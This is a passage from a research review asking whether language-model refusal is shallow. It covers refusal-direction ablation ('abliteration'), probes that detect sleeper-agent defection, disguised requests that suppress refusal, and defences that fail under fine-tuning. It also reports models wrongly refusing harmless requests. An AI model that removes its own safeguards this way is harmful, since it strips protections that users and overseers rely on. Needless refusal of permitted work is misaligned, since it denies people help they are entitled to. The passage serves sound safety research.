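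*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies similar methods to answers a model settles on before reasoning, on tasks such as spotting anachronisms. It reports how often steering changes the answer and how often it makes the reply unreadable. The second rate matters because strong enough steering can stop a model from giving its usual answer just by garbling its text.

### A choice that depends on one cue

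A model trained to respond to a hidden trigger makes a choice that is shallow by design. Researchers at Anthropic had trained models to behave normally until a cue appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then do something harmful, such as inserting security flaws into code. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) asked whether they could tell from the activations when such a model was about to defect.

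"Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" describes a direction built from the difference between a model's activations when it answers "yes" and "no" to generic questions, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. Building it required no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. In the middle layers, the projection onto this direction predicted defection with an AUROC above 0.99. This shows that the choice can be read from the direction, but leaves open whether the direction controls it.

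The researchers warned that their training method might have made defection unusually easy to detect. The example is still useful for the dispute about refusal, because the models are known to have been trained to base their choice on a single superficial cue. Evidently, a shallow choice can be read cleanly along one direction. An equally clear example of a deep choice is still missing.

### When steering fails

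Studies of a single behaviour make directions look more reliable than they are, because researchers are more likely to publish a direction that works. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, avoided some of this bias by testing dozens of behaviours from existing datasets, including stated opinions and personality traits. They used questions with two answers and measured how far adding a direction moved the model towards the intended one.

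The effect of steering varied greatly between questions. For some behaviours, steering moved the model the wrong way on nearly half the questions, even when the average effect was in the intended direction. Some directions also reflected incidental features of the test, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B.

Few of these were choices about whether to act, so they don't directly refute a claim about acting and declining. But the arithmetic at the output applies to any two answers, and here it did not produce a direction that worked reliably across prompts. One would expect these failures if the best direction for one question points away from the best direction for another.

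Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similarly mixed results and a partial explanation. Steering worked better when the differences between pairs of opposed examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated. Both conditions depend on how a particular model represents a particular behaviour, so a behaviour with two possible answers may not meet either.

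### How far the claim holds

The argument that any act-or-decline choice would look like refusal does not hold in every case. In Gemma 2 9B, removing a direction that accounts for nearly all safety refusals leaves most other refusals in place. In GLM-Z1-9B, researchers could read a choice with high accuracy but had little success changing it. The reliability studies show that two-way answers often have no single direction that works across questions.

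Researchers can often predict a model's choice from a direction, and they can usually find a direction that shifts the choice to some extent, whether or not the choice has anything to do with safety. In the models tested so far, some choices, such as whether to call a tool, are about as steerable as refusal. Having a steerable direction is therefore not specific to safety training, and a critic who calls refusal shallow only because it has one would have to call tool use shallow too.

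But we can't use these examples to estimate how likely a *well-grounded* choice is to have a single direction, which is the probability used in the Bayesian calculation, because nobody selected them for being well grounded. In Qwen3-4B, the choice to use a tool depended little on whether the model could answer without it, and the hidden-trigger models were shallow by design.

A fair comparison would start with choices whose basis researchers had established without looking for a direction. For example, they could train a model to approve or decline fictional loan applications using ten relevant facts that interact, so that a large debt matters less when the applicant has savings. They would then change one fact at a time in new applications and check that the decision changed when it should. A second copy of the model could learn to make the same kind of decision from a superficial cue, declining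 whenever the application contained a particular word.

Researchers would then look for a direction in both copies using the 2024 experiment's method, with the same number of prompts, the same search over layers and the same tests on new applications. They would need to test both removing and adding the direction, and to set the projection to its usual value on approved applications rather than to zero, since the tool-call results show that zero can be misleading. They would also need to compare the results with those from random directions and check that the replies still made sense.

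One pair of models would not be enough, because the result might depend on the task. If 18 of 20 well-grounded choices passed the tests that refusal passed, the chance in the earlier calculation would be about 0.90, and refusal's single direction would be almost no evidence of shallowness. If only 6 passed, the chance would be about 0.30, and the direction would be fairly strong evidence, provided most of the shallow choices passed.

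## What the model computes before it refuses

If the refusal direction only carries the outcome of a decision, evidence that the decision is well grounded has to come from what the model computes before it writes that direction, and from how its choices change with the request.

### Signs of a well-grounded refusal

A well-grounded refusal depends on what a request asks for, not on how it is worded. "How do I kill the bedroom lights?" contains a violent verb but is harmless, while a request for help cheating a pensioner out of her savings can be polite. Researchers can test for this by changing a request's wording while keeping the harm the same, or by changing the harm while keeping the wording similar.

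A model whose refusals are well grounded should also refuse requests involving kinds of harm that were missing from its training examples. A model that had memorised a list of forbidden subjects would refuse requests about those subjects and little else.

The most direct evidence that refusal isn't shallow would be an intermediate judgement that causes it. To test for causation, researchers have to change the judgement and check whether refusal changes too, because a judgement can be readable from the activations without affecting refusal. "Judgement" here means a pattern that tracks something about the request and influences the model's output, whether or not the model believes or cares about anything.

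### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just before the reply

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its choice to refuse it. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. In these models, a few fixed tokens after the user's last word mark where the request ends and the reply begins. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last of these fixed tokens.

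The model can use the whole request at both positions, but refusal depended partly on the fixed tokens that follow the instruction. Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful requests with these tokens and 59% without them. The researchers suspected that the models detect that a request is harmful by the end of the instruction and form the signal to refuse only after that.

To check this, the researchers used requests that the models got wrong, because in these cases harmfulness and refusal don't occur together. Some were harmful requests that a model answered, and others were harmless requests that it refused, such as "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?" At each position and layer, the researchers computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. They then measured which average the activations for the wrongly handled requests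 resembled more.

| Request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, although in Llama 2 this showed only in the later layers. The wrongly refused requests came from a collection that also supplied some of the prompts in the harmless average, so a shared style may help to explain why those requests fell near that average. It can't explain why the same requests resembled the opposite group a few tokens later.

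*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* describes an earlier study with a similar result. In that study, by Zheng and colleagues (2024), a developer's standing instructions barely changed the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations. The instructions instead moved the activations along a different direction, which affected how readily the model refused.

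Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction just before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. This alone proves little, because a model could store the same information in different forms at different tokens.

Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3 the harmfulness direction raised refusal to 94% at the best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2 the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect. The researchers suggest that the harm signal influences whether a model refuses but is sometimes not enough to cause a refusal.

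### The reply-inversion test

Replies to ordinary requests can't show whether the two directions do different things. A model could answer a request for a cake recipe with "Sorry" because one direction made it treat the request as dangerous, or because the other only made it produce words of refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a task in which the model should answer with an agreeable word when it judges a request harmful.

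Zhao and colleagues put the request inside a question. In the example from their slides, they tell the model that a user wants to make a cake and ask whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Without any intervention, it answers "No".

"No" is a typical refusing word, while "Certainly" usually opens a helpful reply. If adding a direction makes the cake request seem harmful, the model should switch from "No" to "Certainly", but if the direction only promotes refusing words, the model should stay with "No". For a request to make a bomb, where the correct answer is "Certainly", the researchers subtract the direction instead.

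| Request in the question | Intervention | Answer if the direction carries harm | Answer if it carries refusing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Add the direction | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the direction | No | Certainly |

The harmfulness direction produced the answers in the third column, and the refusal direction generally produced those in the fourth. Other wordings of the question gave similar results. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly", as expected if the subtraction made agreeable words more likely without making the request seem more dangerous.

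The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the last ones before the reply. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they limited it to the request. Part of the difference in results may therefore come from where they added each direction. Still, if the refusal direction carried a judgement of harm that the model could use at any token, adding it to the request alone should have changed the answer.

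In an informal online discussion of the work, a reader raised a different objection, that answering "No" to a question is not the same as refusing to answer it. If the refusal direction makes a model say "No" here, it has not produced a true refusal, which may undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. Adding it makes the model decline or produce other words with a refusing sense, depending on the context, so it may work in a shallower way than a true refusal. They considered it an open question whether language models represent the idea of declining to answer, or whether refusing, for a model, just means producing words with that sense. The reader then asked what would happen if the model didn't have to answer "Certainly" or "No". The researchers expected some replies to decline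 to answer and others to amount to "No".

A forced choice between two words can't distinguish a direction for declining from a direction for producing the words of a refusal. The made-up objection to yoga in the 2024 experiment suggests that the direction can produce more than a stock phrase when the model writes freely. But the test was meant to settle whether the refusal direction is a judgement of harm, and neither possibility makes it one.

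Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof that models can encode harm separately from refusal, and warn that the two may also mix. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### From particular harms to a general one

Steering along a harmfulness direction doesn't show how a model detects harm. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced some of the computation involved in its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activity into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and mapped how the features affected one another on particular prompts.

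When someone asks Haiku how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for dangerous weapon requests, which then activate features for harmful requests in general. The general features promote "I", the word Haiku usually starts a refusal with.

Another request requires Haiku to infer the harm. It refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together, but will write one for either product alone. The mixture gives off toxic gas, so a list of forbidden words would catch this request only if it included the combination.

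The clearest causal evidence came from a disguised request to make a bomb, where refusal depended on what the person wanted and not just on an alarming word. Haiku wrote the word "bomb" but did not refuse at once. The researchers suspected it had not yet connected the word with a request to make one. When they artificially activated a feature for making a bomb, the features for harmful requests also became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating features for the word "bomb" in more general contexts raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

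That result comes from one prompt and an intervention at ten times the feature's later natural strength. The Anthropic team also chose to report cases in which its method gave a clear picture, and the method failed on many others.

The team found the same broad structure beyond single prompts, with features for particular harms, such as software backdoors, feeding into more general features for harmful requests. The features most influential across 200 harmful prompts formed several loose groups, which suggested to the team that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

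Zhao and colleagues found a similar narrowing in smaller models. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. The corresponding average for the refusal direction was 0.89. The differences between harmfulness directions affected Qwen2's answers in the reply-inversion test. Subtracting the matching direction made the model answer "No" to every harmful request in this category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of requests, and subtracting an average over all categories for 52%.

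Models therefore have some information about the kind of harm before they refuse, and much of it is missing from the refusal direction. If that direction mainly encoded whether the model refuses, we would expect it to look the same for every category of harm.

Refusal from ignorance works the other way round in Haiku. "Can't answer" features are active by default in a conversation, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport but says it has no record of an athlete called Michael Batkin. When researchers weakened the known-answer features in the Jordan case, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty, so this intermediate judgement also has a causal effect on the response. But the judgement is rough. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper he didn't write. The researchers think that recognising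 his name may have suppressed the "can't answer" features even though Haiku didn't know the answer.

### What base models already represent

Arditi and colleagues found that base models already separate harmful requests from harmless ones along the refusal direction, so safety training may reuse an existing representation of harm.

The Anthropic team reached a compatible conclusion about Haiku. The features for particular harms responded mostly to ordinary text like that used in the first stage of training, while the general features for harmful requests responded mostly to conversations. When the team searched only ordinary text for features, they found very few for refusal. They suggest that the model first learns about many separate harms, and later training connects these to a general feature and to refusal.

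*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training changes the refusal direction. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so researchers can compute a refusal direction from them, but it has only a limited effect when they apply it to the post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to alter the representation it reuses, as well as connect it to refusal.

Both sides of the dispute can use these results. If refusal draws on knowledge from a huge body of text, it may rest on far more than a few thousand examples of requests to decline. A critic can answer that safety training then added only a thin connection between this knowledge and the reply, which is one meaning of "shallow". The early representation may also involve less knowledge than this suggests, because a base model could separate harmful requests from harmless ones partly by the distinctive words used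 in texts about weapons and fraud.

### Refusals that follow the wording

The best direct test suggests that refusal depends more on a request's content than on its wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that removing alarming words from harmful requests had little or no effect on refusal, while adding such words to harmless requests mainly caused mistaken refusals.

Those mistakes show that the model is reacting to something other than harm. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues that traced the mistakes to shortcuts in how models attend to harmful words.

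The cue can also be an ordinary phrase. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from harmful training examples and kept the remaining phrases, which it calls refusal triggers. Among harmless requests, those a model refused had activations closer to the triggers' activations than those it answered. For example, a model trained to refuse many requests that begin "Write a tutorial on" may learn to treat that opening as a small sign of danger.

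Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, raise a related doubt about the evidence that models represent harm. They found that methods using only short sequences of words detected malicious requests about as well as probes of the model's activations. Tests on data with the harmful meaning removed confirmed that the probes relied on instruction patterns and trigger words. A probe's high accuracy in separating harmful from harmless requests is therefore weak evidence of a judgement of harm. The reply-inversion test doesn't depend on such accuracy, but its directions were drawn from similar sets of prompts.

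Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness measure also generalised poorly when they used it to classify prompts from other collections without adding examples of the new types of content. On one collection of user conversations, it caught 34% of unsafe prompts with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama 3. On a collection for testing content moderation, its detection rates with Qwen2 ranged from 20% to 51%, depending on the type of harm. Adding a small number of examples of the relevant type, such as 50, raised these rates to between 83% and 95%.

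Many of the moderation examples were hostile statements rather than requests, so a measure built on requests could be expected to do poorly on them. The models may also represent these harms along directions that the measure missed. But the results give little support to the idea that the models make one general judgement of harm that covers unfamiliar cases.

One person's informal experiment, described online, suggests that a prompt's tone can affect its projection onto a refusal direction more than its content does. The experimenter built the direction from phrases of refusal and agreement in nine small models, then compared commands ("Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb") with statements on the same subject, and compared both with harmless versions about candles. Phrasing a prompt as a command affected the projection about eight times as much as making its subject harmful. The command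 about candles had a higher projection than the one about bombs.

This direction came from a different method, and the experiment didn't test whether it controlled refusal, so the result doesn't show that the 2024 direction tracks grammar. The difference between a command and a statement also matters for refusal, because a statement contains no request to refuse. Still, blunt commands may be one of the differences in wording that a direction picks up.

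### The same request in another language

Translating a harmful request changes its wording but not its harm. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared refusal across 23 languages in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text online, such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9% in six with very little, such as Swahili and Khmer. They still answered most harmless requests in these six languages, so the lower refusal rate was not simply due to confusion.

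The researchers computed a direction from harmful and harmless requests in the ten common languages. It also separated harmful from harmless requests in the other languages, usually with an AUROC above 0.85, but the level of the projections changed. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection exceeds 4, and that in English harmful requests score about 6 and harmless ones about 1. If every score falls by 3 in Swahili, harmful requests score about 3 and harmless ones about −2. The projection separates them as well as before, but the model answers both because neither score exceeds 4.

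Adding more of the direction restored many of the missing refusals, as this explanation predicts, but the model still didn't refuse some requests. The study used the same direction to measure harm and to change refusal, so it isn't independent evidence that the two are separate. A single signal that is too weak in some languages would also fit the results.

These refusals are poorly grounded if judged by how well they follow the content of requests. Changing the language of a request halved the refusal rate, even though language doesn't affect how harmful a request is. Much of the information about harm was still present, so the failure seems to lie largely in how the models used it.

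### The geometry of mistaken refusals

If a model refuses harmful requests because it judges them harmful, but refuses harmless ones because of assorted cues, the mistaken refusals should be less uniform inside the model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for this difference. They gave a model harmless tasks involving sensitive text, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?", and counted any refusal as a mistake.

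They computed a direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions the single best direction could capture.

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Llama, one global direction describes refusals of harmful requests well, while mistaken refusals depend much more on the task. The difference has the same sign in Qwen and Gemma but is small. Maskey and colleagues therefore treat the result for mistaken refusals as established only in Llama. Their detailed analysis of that model used 48 mistaken refusals, all in translation or sentiment analysis.

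Ablating Llama's global direction reduced refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and mistaken refusals from 55% to 25%, so mistaken refusals also depend on the global direction, but less completely. An intervention tailored to each task eliminated mistaken refusals but also reduced refusal of harmful requests to 30%.

Zhao and colleagues found that mistaken refusals resemble other refusals just before the reply, whereas Maskey and colleagues found that in Llama, mistaken refusals are close to answered requests for the same task. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this apparent conflict. Translating a sentence and analysing its sentiment are so different that the task dominates any comparison of whole activations, and a small shift towards refusal hardly shows.

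Error rates are better evidence than geometry of whether the model's refusals are grounded in harm. In a larger set of prompts, Llama wrongly refused 24% of requests to pick out keywords from a text but only 1.6% of requests to label its parts of speech. Neither task adds dangerous information to what the user supplied, so the gap is hard to justify by a difference in harm.

Some requests can't be classified as right or wrong to refuse. *Risk and Refusal* points out that most studies measure whether a model complies, not whether its reply is good. When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, a model can avoid giving dangerous information and still respond badly.

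### What a surviving judgement of harm is worth

Zhao and colleagues gave three models further training that made them comply with harmful requests and found that the harm signal at the end of the instruction barely changed. Similarly, some disguised requests lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high, though persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both signals. So a model can stop refusing and still represent a request as harmful.

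In some models, patterns that distinguish kinds of harm form earlier in the computation than the refusal direction, and changing them changes what the model does. This makes the ease of removing refusal weaker evidence that a model poorly understands what it refuses.

The reply is that a model's internal judgement that a request is harmful protects nobody if it no longer affects what the model does. The evidence also supports calling refusal shallow in the sense that it is poorly connected to the rest of the model's computation. In the less common languages, information about harm often failed to produce a refusal even in the unmodified model.

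When a model judges a request harmful but doesn't refuse it, researchers can still use that judgement to improve refusal or flag the request. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the harm signal and strengthen or remove the refusal direction accordingly, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each of the six languages. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. Zhao and colleagues used their harm signal to flag requests directly. In Qwen2, it caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that the model had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content.

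Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out these safeguards, just as they can leave out standing instructions, so the argument about expected harm still applies in full to those models.

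## Whether refusal can be trained to resist removal

Lasting protection for an open-weight model has to come from the model itself, so researchers have tried to train refusals that survive ablation. Their results also bear on whether refusal is shallow, because if training can make refusal harder or easier to remove without changing the model's grounds for refusing, ease of removal is poor evidence about those grounds.

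Labunets found that one direction covers refusals of such varied requests partly because of how the refusals begin. Safety datasets often repeat a few openings, such as "I'm sorry", and this repetition affects where training moves the activations.

### How a repeated opening concentrates training

In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty for each word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. For a refusal that opens with the word r, the penalty is:

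penalty = −log p(r) = −(score of r) + log(total)

The model divides by the total to turn scores into probabilities. The score of r is w_r · h plus any constant, where w_r is the list stored for the word r and h is the last activation.

The gradient of this penalty has two parts. The first is −w_r. The second is the average of all the stored lists, weighted by the probability of each word, which Labunets writes as Wp. Together they give:

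gradient = −w_r + Wp

Training lowers the penalty, so it pushes the activation the opposite way, towards w_r and away from the words the model currently expects.

In the three-number model used earlier, "Sorry" had the stored list (2, 0, 1) and "Sure" had (0, 1, 1). Suppose that before refusal training, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.95 on a request about malware. Wp is then (0.1, 0.95, 1), and the push towards "Sorry" is (1.9, −0.95, 0). On a request about fraud, the model might give the two words equal probability, which makes the push (1, −0.5, 0). The second push is about half as long, but both point along (2, −1, 0), the list for "Sorry" minus the list for "Sure", whatever the subject of the request.

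A real vocabulary has many thousands of words, so Wp varies more between requests and can cancel or redirect part of w_r. The pushes point in similar directions only if Wp doesn't vary too much.

Training also changes activations indirectly, by adjusting the model's parameters. Labunets measured this effect in OLMo 2 1B, a small chat model from Ai2, by giving it one tiny training step on a single request, recording how the activation moved, and then restoring the parameters. In a middle layer, steps that trained the model towards a refusal moved the activations towards the refusal direction on average. Steps towards random English words, or towards the answers the model gives after ablation, moved them the other way. The main direction of movement only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56, ignoring sign.

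### Stable rank

Labunets measures how concentrated these movements are using the *stable rank*, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors is spread across. It is the sum of the vectors' squared lengths, divided by the largest part of that sum that lies along any single direction. Vectors that all lie along one line have a stable rank of 1.

The opening words have a stable rank of their own. If each word has its own axis, a refusal that begins with "I" is one unit along the "I" axis, and the formula reduces to:

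stable rank of the openings = 1 / share of the commonest opening

If all the refusals begin with the same word, the stable rank is 1. If 60 out of 80 (75%) do, it is 1.33. If there are eight equally common openings, it is 8. The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, so in the second example the other 20 refusals could begin with one word or with 20 different ones without changing it. Adding a few unusual refusals to a dataset therefore has little effect on the stable rank.

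The pushes can be less varied than the openings. In the three-number model, suppose half the refusals begin with "Sorry" and half with the second refusing word, whose stored list was (0, 2, 1). The openings then have a stable rank of 2. If the model starts out almost certain to say "Sure", the pushes are about (2, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their stable rank is only 1.15, because the first push is much longer and the second partly opposes it.

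Variety at the output also may not reach the middle layers, where ablation works. Labunets proves that it will if the later layers transform every request's gradient in the same way and don't stretch some directions far more than others. Real layers don't meet either condition exactly. But when OLMo 2 1B's parameters stayed fixed and only the target openings changed, the gradients' stable rank roughly doubled from the last layer to a middle one, regardless of how many openings there were.

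### Training with up to 16 openings

In the released version of OLMo 2 1B, refusals are highly concentrated in a few directions. Labunets compared the activations for 60 harmful requests with the harmless average, and repeated this on seven datasets. The differences had stable ranks, a measure of how many directions they mainly occupy, of about 1 to 3 out of a possible 60. The movements from single training steps had similar stable ranks.

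The next comparison used sets of 80 harmful requests. The dataset's refusals for each set had between 1 and 16 different openings. Sets with more openings had higher stable ranks, and ablation increased harmful answers less on those sets. However, it removed only slightly fewer refusals, and requests that attract unusual refusals may differ from the others in more than how their refusals open.

A fine-tuning experiment avoided that problem by keeping the requests the same. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry questions that the model normally answered and trained separate copies to refuse them. Each copy learned 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings, used about equally often. By the formula, these sets of openings had stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. The copies learned at different speeds, so Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the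 questions.

Copies with more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, mostly in the middle and later layers, and ablating one direction removed fewer of their refusals. Throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, which on 40 questions is 22 and 15 fewer refusals, respectively.

Wording wasn't the only thing that affected how many refusals ablation removed. In both of these copies, ablation removed the most refusals during a short period of training and fewer later, although the openings stayed the same. Similarly, the supervised fine-tuning version of OLMo 2 1B had a refusal direction and stable rank similar to those of the later released versions, but ablation removed far fewer refusals from it. So models with nearly the same geometry can differ in how easily people can remove refusal.

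These results come from one small model and English text, with a few dozen prompts at a time. Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, which favours the attacker. Labunets also ablated only one direction, so varied openings might give little protection against someone who removes several. The analysis covers only the first word of a reply and only supervised fine-tuning. Labunets warns that varied wording alone is "unlikely a complete defense".

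### What the wording experiment means for the dispute

The chemistry questions were harmless, so the model had no good reason to refuse them. Changing the refusals' opening words gave the model no new information about the questions, but it changed how many directions the refusals filled and how many refusals ablation removed. This supports the view that the number of directions is weak evidence of whether a refusal is well grounded.

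Refusal that relies on stock openings can fairly be called shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense, where safety training governs only the first few tokens of a reply. But that sense describes which part of the reply training has changed. A model could learn to say "I'm sorry" after carefully assessing the request or after spotting one word, and the repeated opening would concentrate the pushes in both cases.

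The experiment also undermines the claim that every yes-or-no choice must be one-dimensional. Every copy chose between answering and refusing the same 40 questions, but a single direction controlled less of that choice in some copies than in others.

A defender can point out that a model with 16 openings must choose which one to use as well as whether to refuse. The extra directions might represent only the choice of opening, just as the 11 kinds of refusal that Joad and colleagues studied differed mainly in how the model refused. But then one direction would still determine whether the model refused, and ablating it should have worked as well as before. The defender would have to add that the difference of averages was a worse estimate of that direction in the copies with more openings. This is possible, and an experiment that ablates only one estimated direction can't rule it out. The stable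 rank can't rule it out either, because it counts all the variation in the activations, including variation that doesn't affect whether the model refuses.

It could still be true that models *tend* to store such a choice along one direction because it is efficient. But repetitive training data could instead explain this tendency, and some experiments directly support that explanation.

### Longer refusals that give reasons

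In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) started from a similar idea, that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to remove. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusal by ablation.) They used GPT-4o to help write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains why helping would be wrong. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary questions and answers.

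The table shows how often each model refused 550 harmful questions before and after ablation.

| Model | Original refusals | Longer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% → 20.7% | 100.0% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100.0% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100.0% → 96.7% |

The training lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Ablation then did more damage than it had done to the original models. Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and only 89.1% of its replies were still coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become more entangled with the model's other abilities. However, Qwen2.5 3B lost only half a point on MMLU and still refused 90.9% of the questions, so refusal can survive ablation without much entanglement.

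The explanations in these refusals don't show that the models refuse for those reasons, any more than the made-up objection to yoga did. The new refusals also differ from the old ones in length, variety and when the model declines, since the overview comes first. The researchers compared their models with the originals, not with copies given the same amount of training on short refusals, so the results don't show which difference mattered. The judge rated replies as safe or unsafe, so a reply that gave the neutral overview and never declined could have counted as a refusal.

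### Training against the loss of the refusal direction

A more direct approach is to ablate the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They had found that four ways of disguising harmful requests all moved a model's activations against the refusal direction, and that the disguises largely stopped working when they restored the activations' usual projection onto it. They hoped that a model trained without its clearest sign of harm would learn to use others, and reported that the method made three models more resistant to disguised requests.

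Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, also simulated ablation during training, each time at the layer where it did the most harm. The training helped, but ablation still succeeded about half the time or more. Its success rate fell from 93% to 49% in an otherwise undefended model, and from 80% to 64% and 76% to 55% in models that already had one of two other defences.

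In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) tried to hide the refusal signal by editing the model's parameters. After ablation, the edited Llama-3-8B scored only 2.16 points higher on refusal than the original. Gemma-2-9B scored 14.70 points higher, but its rate of harmful output stayed about the same and its usefulness suffered more.

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison, testing seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their own defence trains a model so that its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction, while preserving the original model's refusals and answers. An attacker who subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones then learns little about how the model refuses.

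They scored harm from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied with harmful requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary ablation produced a harm score of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with theirs. The defended model wrongly refused about 6% of harmless prompts, compared with 5% for the original. By this measure, the two models made nearly the same choices, but the defended model's refusal was far harder to remove. This is better evidence than the chemistry experiment that ease of removal can change while the grounds for refusing stay roughly the same. It isn't conclusive, because two models can make the same choices on a set of test prompts for different reasons.

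The older defences did less well. On a single score that Brugere and colleagues used to combine harm, reply quality and general knowledge, the method of Yu and colleagues did worse than the undefended model on five of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues were comparing their own defence with others, which they retrained at their published settings, and those settings may not suit every model. They also tuned several of the other defences, which improved most of them but didn't close the gap with their own defence on Qwen2.5 7B.

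They also found that a low harm score can be misleading, because a model that hardly helps anyone also gives attackers no harmful help. Latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave well while researchers disturb its activations, brought the average harm score of Llama-3.2-1B down to 0.003, but the model then refused 86% of harmless prompts. Truong's method also produced low scores in some models, partly because their replies had become incoherent or evasive.

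None of the defences withstood further training. The table shows harm scores for Llama-3.2-1B after the most damaging attack on its refusal directions and after only 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning.

| Defence | After removing directions | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Brugere and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Kuo and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Truong | 0.53 | 0.72 |
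| Yu and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.004 | 0.79 |

This test covered only one small model, but every defence ended up scoring close to the undefended model. Even the refusals that had applied to almost every request disappeared. Anyone who claims that refusal is hard to remove therefore has to specify the method of removal. A defence against ablation alone may just lead people to return to fine-tuning.

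### Safety from the start of training

The defences described so far alter a finished chat model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead changed the text a model first learns language from. They removed unsafe passages, rewrote others as educational or cautionary material, labelled harmful text, and included examples of refusals. They then trained the models further on harmless maths problems, which can accidentally weaken safety, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Adding refusals gave the lowest success rate, 20.0%, while training on only the safe text increased it.

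In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) applied ablation to versions of this 1.7-billion-parameter model from different stages of the recipe. The version with safe and rewritten text alone refused harmful requests most often at first, but ablation removed many of those refusals. The version with the full recipe changed least. A high refusal rate before ablation therefore did not indicate how well refusal would survive it.

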